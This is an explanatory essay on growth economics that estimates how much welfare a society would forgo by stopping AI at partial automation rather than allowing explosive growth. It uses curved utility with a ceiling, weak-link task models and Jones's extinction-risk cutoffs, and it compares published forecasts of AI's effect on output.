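# How much welfare is lost by stopping at partial automation instead of explosive growth

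## Level gains, growth explosions and the falling value of extra consumption

Economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad outcomes for living standards. Under partial automation, AI and machines perform many or most tasks, but some essential tasks still need people. The economy might become several times richer than today's and then grow no faster than before. Under full automation, machines can perform every task needed to produce goods and ideas. Growth could then become explosive, meaning many times faster than today's 2% a year. In some models, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity.

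Explosive growth would produce enormously more output than partial automation, but the gap in welfare may be much smaller, because an extra dollar matters less to a person who already has many. The size of the welfare gap matters for deciding whether to stop at partial automation because, as Jones (2023) observes in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the world in which AI raises living standards most is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence. A society that stopped would avoid some of that danger but give up the explosive growth. How much welfare it would lose depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

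### Level effects and growth effects

Growth theory has long distinguished getting richer once from growing faster. Robert Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, called the first a "level effect" and the second a "growth effect". A level effect shifts an economy's long-run path up or down without changing its slope, while a growth effect changes the slope. Lucas uses thrift as his example of a level effect, because in the standard growth model of the 1950s a society that saves more ends up wealthier but does not grow faster.

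Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and grows at 2% a year. Its income reaches 200 after 35 years and about 720 after a century. If its starting income is doubled and growth stays at 2%, its income is 400 after 35 years and about 1,450 after a century, always twice what it would have been. If income instead starts at 100 and grows at 4%, it stays below the income of the doubled economy for 35 years, overtakes it in the 36th, and reaches about 5,050 after a century.

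In a true explosion, the growth rate keeps rising. If the growth rate is proportional to income, so that it is 2% when income is 100 and 4% when income is 200, income doubles in 25 years, doubles again in the next 12.5, and becomes infinite in year 50.

A level gain can look like faster growth while it is under way. Lucas calculated that gradually removing an inefficiency worth 5% of output over ten years adds only half a percentage point to annual growth. AI might have a much larger effect. A doubling of income spread over twenty years would add about 3.5 points to annual growth, raising it from 2% to 5.5% in an economy used to 2%. This would still be a level gain, because growth would fall back afterwards. A boom of ten or twenty years is therefore weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

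Whether AI brings a level gain or a growth explosion depends, in the task-based models that economists now use, on how many tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as the joint product of many tasks and assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Every task is then essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. The remaining tasks, the "weak links", limit it to a degree that depends on σ and on their share of costs. If machines can never take over the last 5% of tasks, output rises considerably, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. If machines can take over every task, they produce everything, including the ideas that improve machines, and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti also consider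 a case in between, where the share of tasks that need people approaches zero but never reaches it. Growth may or may not explode in that case, depending on the other assumptions. This is why an explosion is usually said to require the automation of nearly everything. That would not be true if σ were 1 or above, because a single infinitely productive task would then be enough to make output infinite.

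History gives the weak-link view some support. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. No economy has ever been free of weak links, so this record cannot settle what would happen in one that was. Even then, some things might stay scarce. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

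### A utility function with a ceiling

To compare the two outcomes in welfare, one needs a utility function, a rule that turns consumption into welfare. Jones uses a form that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

In these formulas, c is a person's annual consumption and log is the natural logarithm. Marginal utility, the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption, is u′(c) = c^(−γ), where γ is the curvature. A 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by γ%. For a person who consumes ten times as much as today, an extra dollar is worth a tenth of what it is worth now under logarithmic utility, a hundredth if γ = 2 and a thousandth if γ = 3. Jones (2025) gave an everyday example in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, saying that he had no need of a third iPhone but did want more days of life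 to enjoy the Bay Area.

Small differences in γ have large consequences at very high consumption, and utility has an upper limit only if γ is above 1. Each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the doubling before it. When γ = 2, that factor is one half. Starting from a consumption of 1, the first doubling adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, and the sum never passes 1. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the factor is one, so every doubling adds the same 0.69 and the total grows without limit. If γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last.

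The algebra gives the same answer. For γ above 1, the exponent 1−γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The second term of the function then disappears, leaving ū as the utility ceiling. Jones notes that even a singularity would give people a utility of no more than ū a year.

The constant ū also fixes the zero point of the scale, which Jones sets as the utility of being dead. With γ above 1, the consumption term is always negative, so without a positive ū every life, however comfortable, would have a lower utility than death. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so there ū only fixes the zero point. It equals the utility of a person with a consumption of 1.

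### What a year of life is worth

The value of ū has to come from evidence on how people value their lives. Jones defines the value of a year of life as

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

The numerator is the welfare that a year of life brings. Dividing it by marginal utility converts it into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of the person's own consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, v would equal 1, meaning a year of life would be worth what the person consumes in it. When each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, v is usually higher, because a year of life includes the first and most valuable units, such as food and shelter, but is measured against the value of the last and least valuable unit.

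For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, which describes how people trade money against small risks of death. Someone with this valuation would pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. Jones said in his 2025 talk that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation use the same figure. A typical 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6.25 times a year's consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. The calculation is rough because it counts every remaining year equally, without discounting later ones.

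The ceiling now follows. Set today's consumption to 1, so that marginal utility today is also 1 and v(1) is the same thing as u(1). For γ above 1,

6 = ū + 1/(1−γ), and so ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1)

The ceiling is 7 with γ = 2 and 6.5 with γ = 3. Under logarithmic utility, ū equals 6, the utility of an average American today, because log 1 is zero.

At these values of γ, even unlimited consumption can add only a limited amount to welfare. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise a person's utility for a year from 6 to 7, measured in years of present spending valued at today's marginal utility. That gain is worth one year's spending, while being alive for the year is worth six. At γ = 3, the largest possible gain is worth half a year's spending.

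However, the ceiling can be far away, and its distance matters more than its existence. Jones also uses γ = 1.01 to represent nearly logarithmic utility, and the same formula then gives ū = 106. Utility is still finite at infinite consumption, but today's American has reached only 6 of the 106 units.

Curvature also changes how people weigh life against consumption as they grow richer. At γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, so it rises from 6 to 10 years of consumption when consumption grows by 57%. Under logarithmic utility, the same rise requires consumption to grow 55-fold.

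### The share that a level gain captures

Jones's function also yields a simple measure of what a society keeps if it stops at a level gain. He does not present this measure, but it follows in three steps. Let a level gain raise consumption from 1 to x, and let γ be above 1.

The gain from infinite consumption is the distance from today's utility to the ceiling:

ū − u(1) = 1/(γ−1)

The gain from multiplying consumption by x is

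u(x) − u(1) = (1 − x^(1−γ))/(γ−1)

Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the possible gain that the level gain captures:

share captured = 1 − x^(1−γ)

The remaining share, x^(1−γ), is forgone. Doubling consumption therefore captures 50% of the welfare gain from infinite consumption if γ = 2, and 75% if γ = 3.

The shares don't depend on the constant ū, or on the $10 million value of life used to set it. Someone who thinks that figure is far too high or too low should still accept the shares, but not the comparison between consumption and life itself. The shares also don't depend on starting consumption. If γ is the same for everyone, a doubling captures the same share for a poor person as for a rich one, although the poor person has much more utility left to gain and gains far more from the doubling.

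The table applies the formula to several level gains. No share exists under logarithmic utility, so the last column gives the gain there in years of today's consumption.

| Consumption multiplied by | Share captured, γ = 1.5 | Share captured, γ = 2 | Share captured, γ = 3 | Gain under logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 33% | 56% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 55% | 80% | 96% | 1.61 |
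| 10 | 68% | 90% | 99% | 2.30 |
| 50 | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% | 3.91 |
| Infinity | 100% | 100% | 100% | no limit |

The size of the level gain matters most while the gain is still small. At γ = 2, raising consumption fivefold instead of by 50% increases the captured share of the possible welfare gain from a third to four fifths, whereas raising it fiftyfold instead of tenfold adds only eight percentage points. The loss from stopping at partial automation therefore depends heavily on whether it makes people 50% richer or several times richer. The curvature of utility, γ, matters just as much. To capture 90% of the possible gain, consumption must rise about threefold if γ = 3, tenfold if γ = 2 and a hundredfold if γ = 1.5. Which value best describes real people is a difficult empirical question.

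In 2024, Jones said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity" (*At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research). Under the formula, whether this is true depends on γ. Forty years of such growth would raise incomes about fiftyfold. At γ = 2, that captures 98% of what a singularity could add, so the remark is almost exactly right. It is wrong under logarithmic utility, because each further fiftyfold increase would add as much welfare as the first.

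With logarithmic utility, the total benefit is infinite, so any finite gain is a negligible share of it. This is partly because the benchmark is infinite consumption, which no physical economy can deliver. If full automation would eventually multiply consumption by a finite X, a level gain that multiplies it by x captures log x/log X of the benefit. A doubling is then worth about 18% as much as a fiftyfold increase and 10% as much as a thousandfold one. On these numbers, stopping early still seems to lose most of the benefit, but the loss is finite and depends on how much consumption would eventually grow.

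The share formula compares two constant levels of consumption that both begin today and last forever, so it ignores when either would arrive. It also ignores the growth that would happen without AI. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years, which at γ = 2 closes half of today's distance to the ceiling on utility. The formula covers only average consumption, as though it were a single good. It leaves out longer lives, which Jones treats separately because an added year of life brings that whole year's utility, 6 units at today's standard of living, whereas infinite consumption at γ = 2 adds 1 unit to a year the person would have lived anyway.

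## What automating software, all cognitive work or 95% of tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti estimate the level gain from partial automation with a deliberately extreme thought experiment, in which machines become infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks and nothing else changes. If the elasticity σ is below 1, output rises by a finite amount that depends on σ and on s, the share of today's costs that goes to the automated tasks.

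### The weak-link formula

Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Let A be the output of the tasks that machines will take over, and B the output of all the others. When σ is below 1, total output Y follows

Y^(−r) = a·A^(−r) + b·B^(−r), where r = (1−σ)/σ

The constants a and b describe how important each group is, and r is a positive number. In competitive markets, a group's share of total costs equals its term on the right-hand side divided by Y^(−r). The tasks that machines will take over therefore make up a share s = a·(A/Y)^(−r) of costs, and the other tasks make up 1−s = b·(B/Y)^(−r).

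Now let A grow without limit. Because r is positive, A^(−r) shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. If B stays the same, the new level of output, Y′, satisfies

Y′^(−r) = b·B^(−r) = (1−s)·Y^(−r)

Solving for the ratio of new output to old gives the level gain:

x = Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The exponent σ/(1−σ) is 0.43 when σ = 0.3, 1 when σ = 0.5 and 3 when σ = 0.75. For a small group of tasks, the percentage gain in output is roughly the exponent times the tasks' share of costs, so automating tasks that account for 1% of costs adds about 0.4%, 1% or 3% to output.

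### Three applications

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Cognitive work means anything that a remote worker with a computer could do. Labor receives two thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, so its share of output, s, is one third. In their broadest case, people still do only 5% of tasks. Their examples of work that might stay human for decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

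The table applies the formula to all three cases. Its last two columns convert the gains into shares of the largest possible welfare gain, using the share formula 1 − x^(1−γ). This conversion, which Jones and Tonetti do not make, relies on the share formula's simplifications and also assumes that consumption rises in proportion to output.

| Tasks automated | σ | Output multiplied by | Share captured, γ = 2 | Share captured, γ = 3 |
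|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.3 | 1.01 | 1% | 2% |
| | 0.5 | 1.02 | 2% | 4% |
| | 0.75 | 1.06 | 6% | 11% |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 0.3 | 1.19 | 16% | 29% |
| | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 56% |
| | 0.75 | 3.4 | 70% | 91% |
| 95% of tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72% | 92% |
| | 0.5 | 20 | 95% | over 99% |
| | 0.75 | 8,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Automating software adds very little at any of these values of σ, but the gain from automating cognitive work depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used σ = 0.5 and put the gain from cognitive work at 50%. By the end of March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the same formula gave a gain of just under 20%.

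The cost shares are rough too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) count 62% of US employment as cognitive and put labor's share of income at 60% in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper published by the AI company Anthropic. If cognitive workers earned only the average wage, s would be 37%, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 22% instead of 19%. The 95% case is less reliable because it assumes that 95% of tasks account for 95% of costs. If the last 5% of tasks accounted for 10% of costs, output would rise 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3 instead of 3.6-fold.

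Under logarithmic utility and with σ = 0.3, the gain from automating all cognitive work is worth 0.17 years of today's consumption, and the gain from automating 95% of tasks is worth 1.28 years. A fiftyfold rise in consumption would be worth 3.91 years.

### Why weak links also make stopping costly

Weak links make an explosion remote, but stopping early could still give up much of the possible welfare gain, because the same low σ also shrinks the gain from automating anything less than everything. At σ = 0.3 and γ = 2, even if machines did all the programming, accounting, legal drafting and data analysis in the economy, at no cost and in any quantity, people would have only 16% of the welfare that infinite consumption could add.

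Putting the weak-link formula into the share formula gives the share of the possible welfare gain that a society forgoes:

share forgone = (1−s)^((γ−1)σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5 and γ = 2, the exponent is 1, so automating half of all costs captures half of the possible gain and automating 90% captures 90%. The next table shows the share of costs that would have to be automated to capture a given part of the gain, under the same assumptions.

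| σ | To capture half, γ = 2 | To capture 90%, γ = 2 | To capture half, γ = 3 | To capture 90%, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 99.5% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 29% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 54% | 11% | 32% |

At σ = 0.3 and γ = 2, the loss from "broad but incomplete" automation falls to a tenth only when the tasks left to people account for half a percent of today's costs. It is doubtful that automating so much still counts as stopping short. This problem does not arise at σ = 0.75, where automating a little over half of costs is enough.

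Weak links may also make AI dangerous before it brings large benefits. Jones points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest part, damage to one link can be very harmful. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. On these numbers, such an AI might add 1% to output by automating software and still do great harm.

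A low σ could also make partial automation hard to maintain. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn each task from the data that people and machines generate by doing it. When tasks are strong complements (low σ), the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, which generates the data machines need to learn them. Automation eventually becomes complete, though very slowly. When tasks replace one another easily, production can instead concentrate on the tasks with the most data, and automation can remain partial permanently. The contrast weakens if data from one task also help machines with others, because a connected chain of such spillovers leads to full automation at any σ. Still, in this model an economy whose tasks are strong complements would stay partially automated only if someone stopped further automation.

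### What the formula holds fixed

The assumption of infinite productivity makes little difference when σ is low, because a large finite increase achieves most of the same gain. In the production function above, at σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks raises total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase raises it by almost the full 19% that infinite productivity would give. At σ = 0.5, the same increases raise total output by 20% and 43%, out of a possible 50%.

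It matters much more that the formula leaves B unchanged, as though workers displaced by machines did nothing afterwards. *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, shows how much difference their next jobs could make. It uses a language model to classify tasks in a US government database of occupations and finds that people could do 34% of them remotely. At σ = 0.5, which the paper regards as a pessimistic lower bound, automating those tasks would roughly double US output, while the weak-link formula gives only a 50% rise for the same share. Almost all of the gap comes from assuming that half of the displaced workers move to other tasks, which raises the output of those tasks by about a quarter.

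A similar correction to Jones and Tonetti's cognitive case would raise its gain at σ = 0.3 from 19% to almost 50%, and the share captured at γ = 2 from 16% to about a third. This assumes that every displaced worker moves to another job and does as well as the people already in it, and that the amount of capital stays the same.

The 95% case changes more, because once machines supply everything else without limit, total output is proportional to the output of the last 5% of tasks. Doubling the output of those tasks would raise the overall gain from 3.6-fold to 7.2-fold and the share captured at γ = 2 from 72% to 86%. In the limit, the whole workforce would do those tasks. Labor receives two thirds of output today and those tasks only a twentieth, so they would get about thirteen times as much labor, and total output would rise almost fiftyfold. The true figure must be lower, since many accountants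 would make poor electricians or kindergarten teachers. But the 3.6-fold gain applies only if nobody retrains, so it is probably too low for the long run. Jones and Tonetti include this shift of labor in their full growth model but not in the simple formula.

Extra capital would also add to the gain. Korinek and colleagues let both workers and capital adjust in scenarios that run to 2030 and use σ = 0.5. In the most extreme scenario, AI performs or assists with 30% of the work that people used to do and more than doubles productivity on it. Output in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI. That work accounts for about 18% of all costs, so the weak-link formula would give a gain of only 22%, even if productivity on it were infinite. The scenario's gain is larger because displaced workers look for other jobs and the capital stock is 56% larger. The gain falls to 21% if the supply of capital responds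 only weakly to higher returns, and rises to 43% if investors supply any amount at an unchanged return.

Faster research contributes much less by 2030. In the same scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than it would be without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas accumulate slowly. Keeping research at its higher 2030 level would eventually raise the stock by about 10%. Korinek and colleagues think their estimates of the research effects are probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

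The formula also assumes that no new tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, while those machines improved as fast as they actually did. At σ = 0.3, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, would have been at least 87% lower between 1950 and 2023. At σ = 0.1, it would have been at least 57% lower. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks machines performed in each period, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. If it is even roughly right, a society that allowed no new tasks to be automated would give up much of its ordinary growth as well as any explosive growth. A rule that barred only the most general AI systems and let narrower machines keep spreading would reduce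 growth less.

The formula also doesn't allow for tasks that do not exist yet. When tasks are weak links, a new essential task could even lower output by adding another possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version with new varieties of goods, which was considerably more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

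### How easily tasks replace one another

Epoch AI uses farming and textiles to show why the value of σ matters. As machines took over farm work, food became cheap and agriculture shrank from most of the economy to 1% or 2% of US output, which is what happens to an automated sector when σ is below 1. Textiles in Britain during the Industrial Revolution show the pattern when σ is above 1. Power looms made cloth cheap, people bought far more of it, and the textile industry became a key part of the economy.

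For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Gechert and colleagues review many such studies and argue for an average elasticity of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ because, when machines become cheaper, firms can give them tasks that people used to do. This makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

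Spending on computers also suggests that σ is not above 1. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, an input that became so much cheaper should have taken a growing share.

Epoch AI argues that remote and in-person work replace each other far more easily than this. About a third of US workers switched to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting a production function to these data gives an elasticity of about 13, though Epoch AI cautions against taking the exact number seriously. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. Most lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication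 bias suggests a true value closer to 4. Epoch AI finds that, with an elasticity of 10, automating remote work would multiply output more than tenfold, and the gain would keep growing with the number of AI workers.

Neither piece of evidence bears directly on σ. In the pandemic, people took home the tasks that were easiest to do there, and a meeting held by video is still the same task, so the episode is little evidence of whether more accounting could make up for less nursing. Epoch AI accepts that the small fall in output might instead mean that people can do much of their work remotely, but argues that the gain from automating that work would then be large anyway. The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers have the same weakness as those for capital and labor. Firms can move tasks between the two groups, so an elasticity of 4 between kinds of worker is compatible with a much lower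 one between tasks.

The case for a value as low as 0.3 is not secure either. Korinek and colleagues take their 0.5 from earlier work that traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates exceed 1. All this evidence comes from ordinary changes in prices and technology, so it cannot show whether σ would stay the same if a third of all tasks became free and firms had strong reason to redesign production around them.

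A single σ may also be the wrong way to describe the whole economy. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. In an economy where AI can do every job, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some supplementary work without slowing growth. If live theater were supplementary, an economy in which only actors still had jobs could grow as fast as its computing power allowed. Whether growth explodes then depends on which tasks people keep, so counting them could mislead. Under partial automation, leaving people 5% of tasks limits output only if some of those tasks are bottlenecks.

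On balance, the evidence favors a σ below 1 for the economy as a whole, but gives little reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.5. At γ = 2, and before anyone changes jobs, automating cognitive work would capture a sixth of the welfare gain if σ is 0.3 and a third if it is 0.5. Epoch AI's much higher values of σ would make the loss from stopping at cognitive automation small for anyone with a γ of 2 or more.

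### Forecasts of the gain

Most published estimates of AI's effect on output cover the next few years, not how much partial automation could eventually add. The smallest well-known figure comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. This shortcut follows from Hulten's theorem and works well for small changes. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he put the share at 4.6% of US tasks within a decade and the average gain at about 14%, which would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his matching estimate for the increase in total output as 1.1% to 1.6%.

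This result depends more on the small number of tasks than on the modest saving on each. Even if AI became infinitely good at the same 4.6% of tasks, the weak-link formula would give a gain of only 2% at σ = 0.3 and 5% at σ = 0.5.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, respond to Acemoglu with two larger estimates. They expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, by analogy with earlier technological revolutions. They also recalculate Acemoglu's task formula using their own reading of the evidence and get about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, build their estimate up from 65 US industries and find that AI adds up to 0.9 points a year, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services.

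The table compares these forecasts with the estimates for automating whole categories of work. It compounds annual figures over ten years, treats gains in TFP as gains in consumption, and applies the share formula at γ = 2, which none of the sources does.

| Estimate | What AI does | Gain in output or productivity | Share captured, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years | 1.1% to 1.6% | 1% to 2% |
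| Aghion and Bunel | Spreads over ten years | 7% to 14% | 7% to 12% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Spreads over ten years | up to 9% | up to 9% |
| Korinek and colleagues, "substantial" | Performs or assists with 12% of human work by 2030 | 8% | 8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" | Performs or assists with 30% of human work by 2030 | 32% | 24% |
| Jones and Tonetti, σ = 0.3 | Takes over all cognitive work, no date | 19% | 16% |
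| Epoch AI, σ = 0.5 | Takes over all remote work, no date | about 100% | 50% |
| Epoch AI, σ = 10 | Takes over all remote work, no date | over 900% | over 90% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, its use at work and its effect on productivity. When they ran the answers through their model, the median result was an output gain of 8.6% by 2030, close to the "substantial" scenario.

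Their "extreme" scenario produces a larger gain than Jones and Tonetti's cognitive case, although AI has reached only about half of cognitive work. The higher σ, the movement of workers and the extra capital account for the difference. The process would continue past 32%, since output in that scenario is still growing by 15% a year in 2030 and people still do much of the cognitive work that AI could take over.

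## How much extinction risk infinite consumption is worth, starting from today or from partial automation

A society deciding whether to stop at partial automation has to compare the welfare it would forgo with the danger it would avoid. Jones (2024) makes this comparison in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of his 2023 working paper. He calculates a risk cutoff (δ*), the highest one-time probability of human extinction at which a planner would still choose the riskier option. His planner is a utilitarian who adds up the utility of everyone alive now and later and counts extinction as the loss of all of it.

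### Choosing when to switch AI off

Jones first treats AI as a machine that the planner can run for as long as it seems worthwhile. Each year of running it raises consumption by g and carries a fixed probability δ of ending humanity. To keep the algebra simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume a constant amount forever. The planner should run the machine for another year as long as

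δ·v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life, measured in years of consumption, and the right side is the extra growth. The value of a year of life, v(c), rises with consumption, so people eventually become rich enough that the extra growth is no longer worth the risk.

If AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year and carries an annual extinction risk of δ = 1%, the planner stops running it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. Under logarithmic utility, consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point, so the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance. At γ = 3, consumption needs to rise by 27%, so the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

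If δ is 2%, none of these planners starts, because 2% of six years' consumption is 12% of one year's, and the machine adds only 10%. Jones describes both values of δ as completely made up, so the particular stopping dates mean little. But the example shows that a planner with γ = 2 may want to stop at a smaller level gain than broad partial automation could bring.

### A single gamble

Jones's fuller model replaces the adjustable machine with one irreversible choice. Adopting AI exposes humanity to an immediate, one-time extinction risk δ. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and the risk is zero. If U stands for the discounted sum of everyone's utility, the planner adopts AI when

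U(without AI) < (1−δ)·U(with AI)

The cutoff is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones discounts future utility at an effective rate R of 2% a year, which combines impatience, births and a 1% yearly risk of death. At that rate, the whole future has the same total weight as 50 undiscounted years.

When γ = 2, a person with consumption c has a utility of 7 − 1/c, so the utility ceiling is 7. Today's consumption is 1. If a singularity made consumption infinite at once, everyone would have a utility of 7 forever, and total welfare would be 7 × 50 = 350. With steady growth at rate g, people start 1 unit below the ceiling and the gap shrinks at rate g. The discounted sum of the gaps is 1/(R+g), which is 25 for 2% growth and 8.3 for 10% growth. Total welfare is therefore 325 with 2% growth without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7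 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for the singularity.

For any γ above 1, Jones's formula for the singularity is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)·v(c₀)) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)·g₀/R)

where v(c₀) is the value of a year of life today and g₀ is growth without AI. The first factor is the share of the maximum utility that people still lack, which is one seventh at γ = 2. The second is the part of that shortfall that ordinary growth would leave unfilled, which is one half. Multiplying them gives one fourteenth, or 7.1%.

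| Curvature | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These results assume that AI does not lengthen lives. Jones finds far higher cutoffs when it does.

Infinite consumption adds little to 10% growth because 10% growth soon brings people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. At γ = 2, keeping consumption at today's level forever would give 50 fewer units of welfare than the singularity. Ordinary growth makes up 25 of those units, and 10% growth makes up almost 42. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the first two decades, since after 23 years of 10% growth people are ten times richer and have closed nine tenths of the gap to the ceiling. The singularity's main advantage is that it arrives immediately, which still raises the extinction risk worth accepting from 4.9% to 7.1%.

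If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often prefer values of γ above 1. The unappealing result is a reason to distrust the utility function at extreme levels of consumption, but it isn't evidence about how quickly the value of extra consumption falls at ordinary levels.

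When utility has a ceiling, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk in exchange for a singularity. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the singularity cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling anyway, so a patient planner gives more weight to the centuries that extinction would destroy and relatively less to the head start from a singularity. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

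Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower every cutoff.

### Starting from partial automation

Jones compares full AI with no AI. A society that could stop at partial automation has a third option, in which consumption rises by a factor of x and then grows at 2% as before. Jones doesn't consider this case, but his formula extends to it easily. Suppose the rise by a factor of x happens at once, carries no risk of its own, and leaves the discount rate and length of life unchanged.

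Consumption is then x times higher in every future year, so the distance to the ceiling in every year shrinks by the factor x^(1−γ). Welfare under the singularity stays the same. For γ above 1, the new cutoff is therefore

δ*(from partial automation) = x^(1−γ) × δ*(from today)

The multiplier equals the share of the possible welfare gain that remains after a level gain. At γ = 2, doubling consumption raises welfare without the singularity from 325 to 337.5. The singularity would then add 12.5 instead of 25, which lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.6%. For x = 3.6, the gain from automating 95% of tasks when σ is 0.3, the cutoff falls to 2.0%.

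The next table gives singularity cutoffs for several level gains. Its last column assumes that growth slows to 0.5% after partial automation.

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 3, then 2% growth | γ = 2, then 2% growth | γ = 2, then 0.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 2.6% | 7.1% | not applicable |
| 1.19 (cognitive work, σ = 0.3) | 1.8% | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| 1.5 (cognitive work, σ = 0.5) | 1.1% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
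| 2 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| 3.6 (95% of tasks, σ = 0.3) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The slower growth in the last column could happen, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually slows if some tasks always need people. The 0.5% rate is only an illustration, not a figure they give. For x = 3.6 and γ = 2, the slowdown raises the cutoff from 2.0% to 3.2%. Even if growth stopped, the cutoff would be 4.0%, well below today's 7.1%.

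At γ = 2, consumption must rise by at least 60% to make up for a permanent fall in growth from 2% to 0.5%. Automating cognitive work raises it by only 19%, so the cutoff rises to 9.6%. A society with that gain and that slowdown would have more reason to gamble on a singularity than one that had never adopted AI. Whether partial automation is a good stopping point therefore depends on whether ordinary progress can continue afterward, as well as on how much consumption rises at the start.

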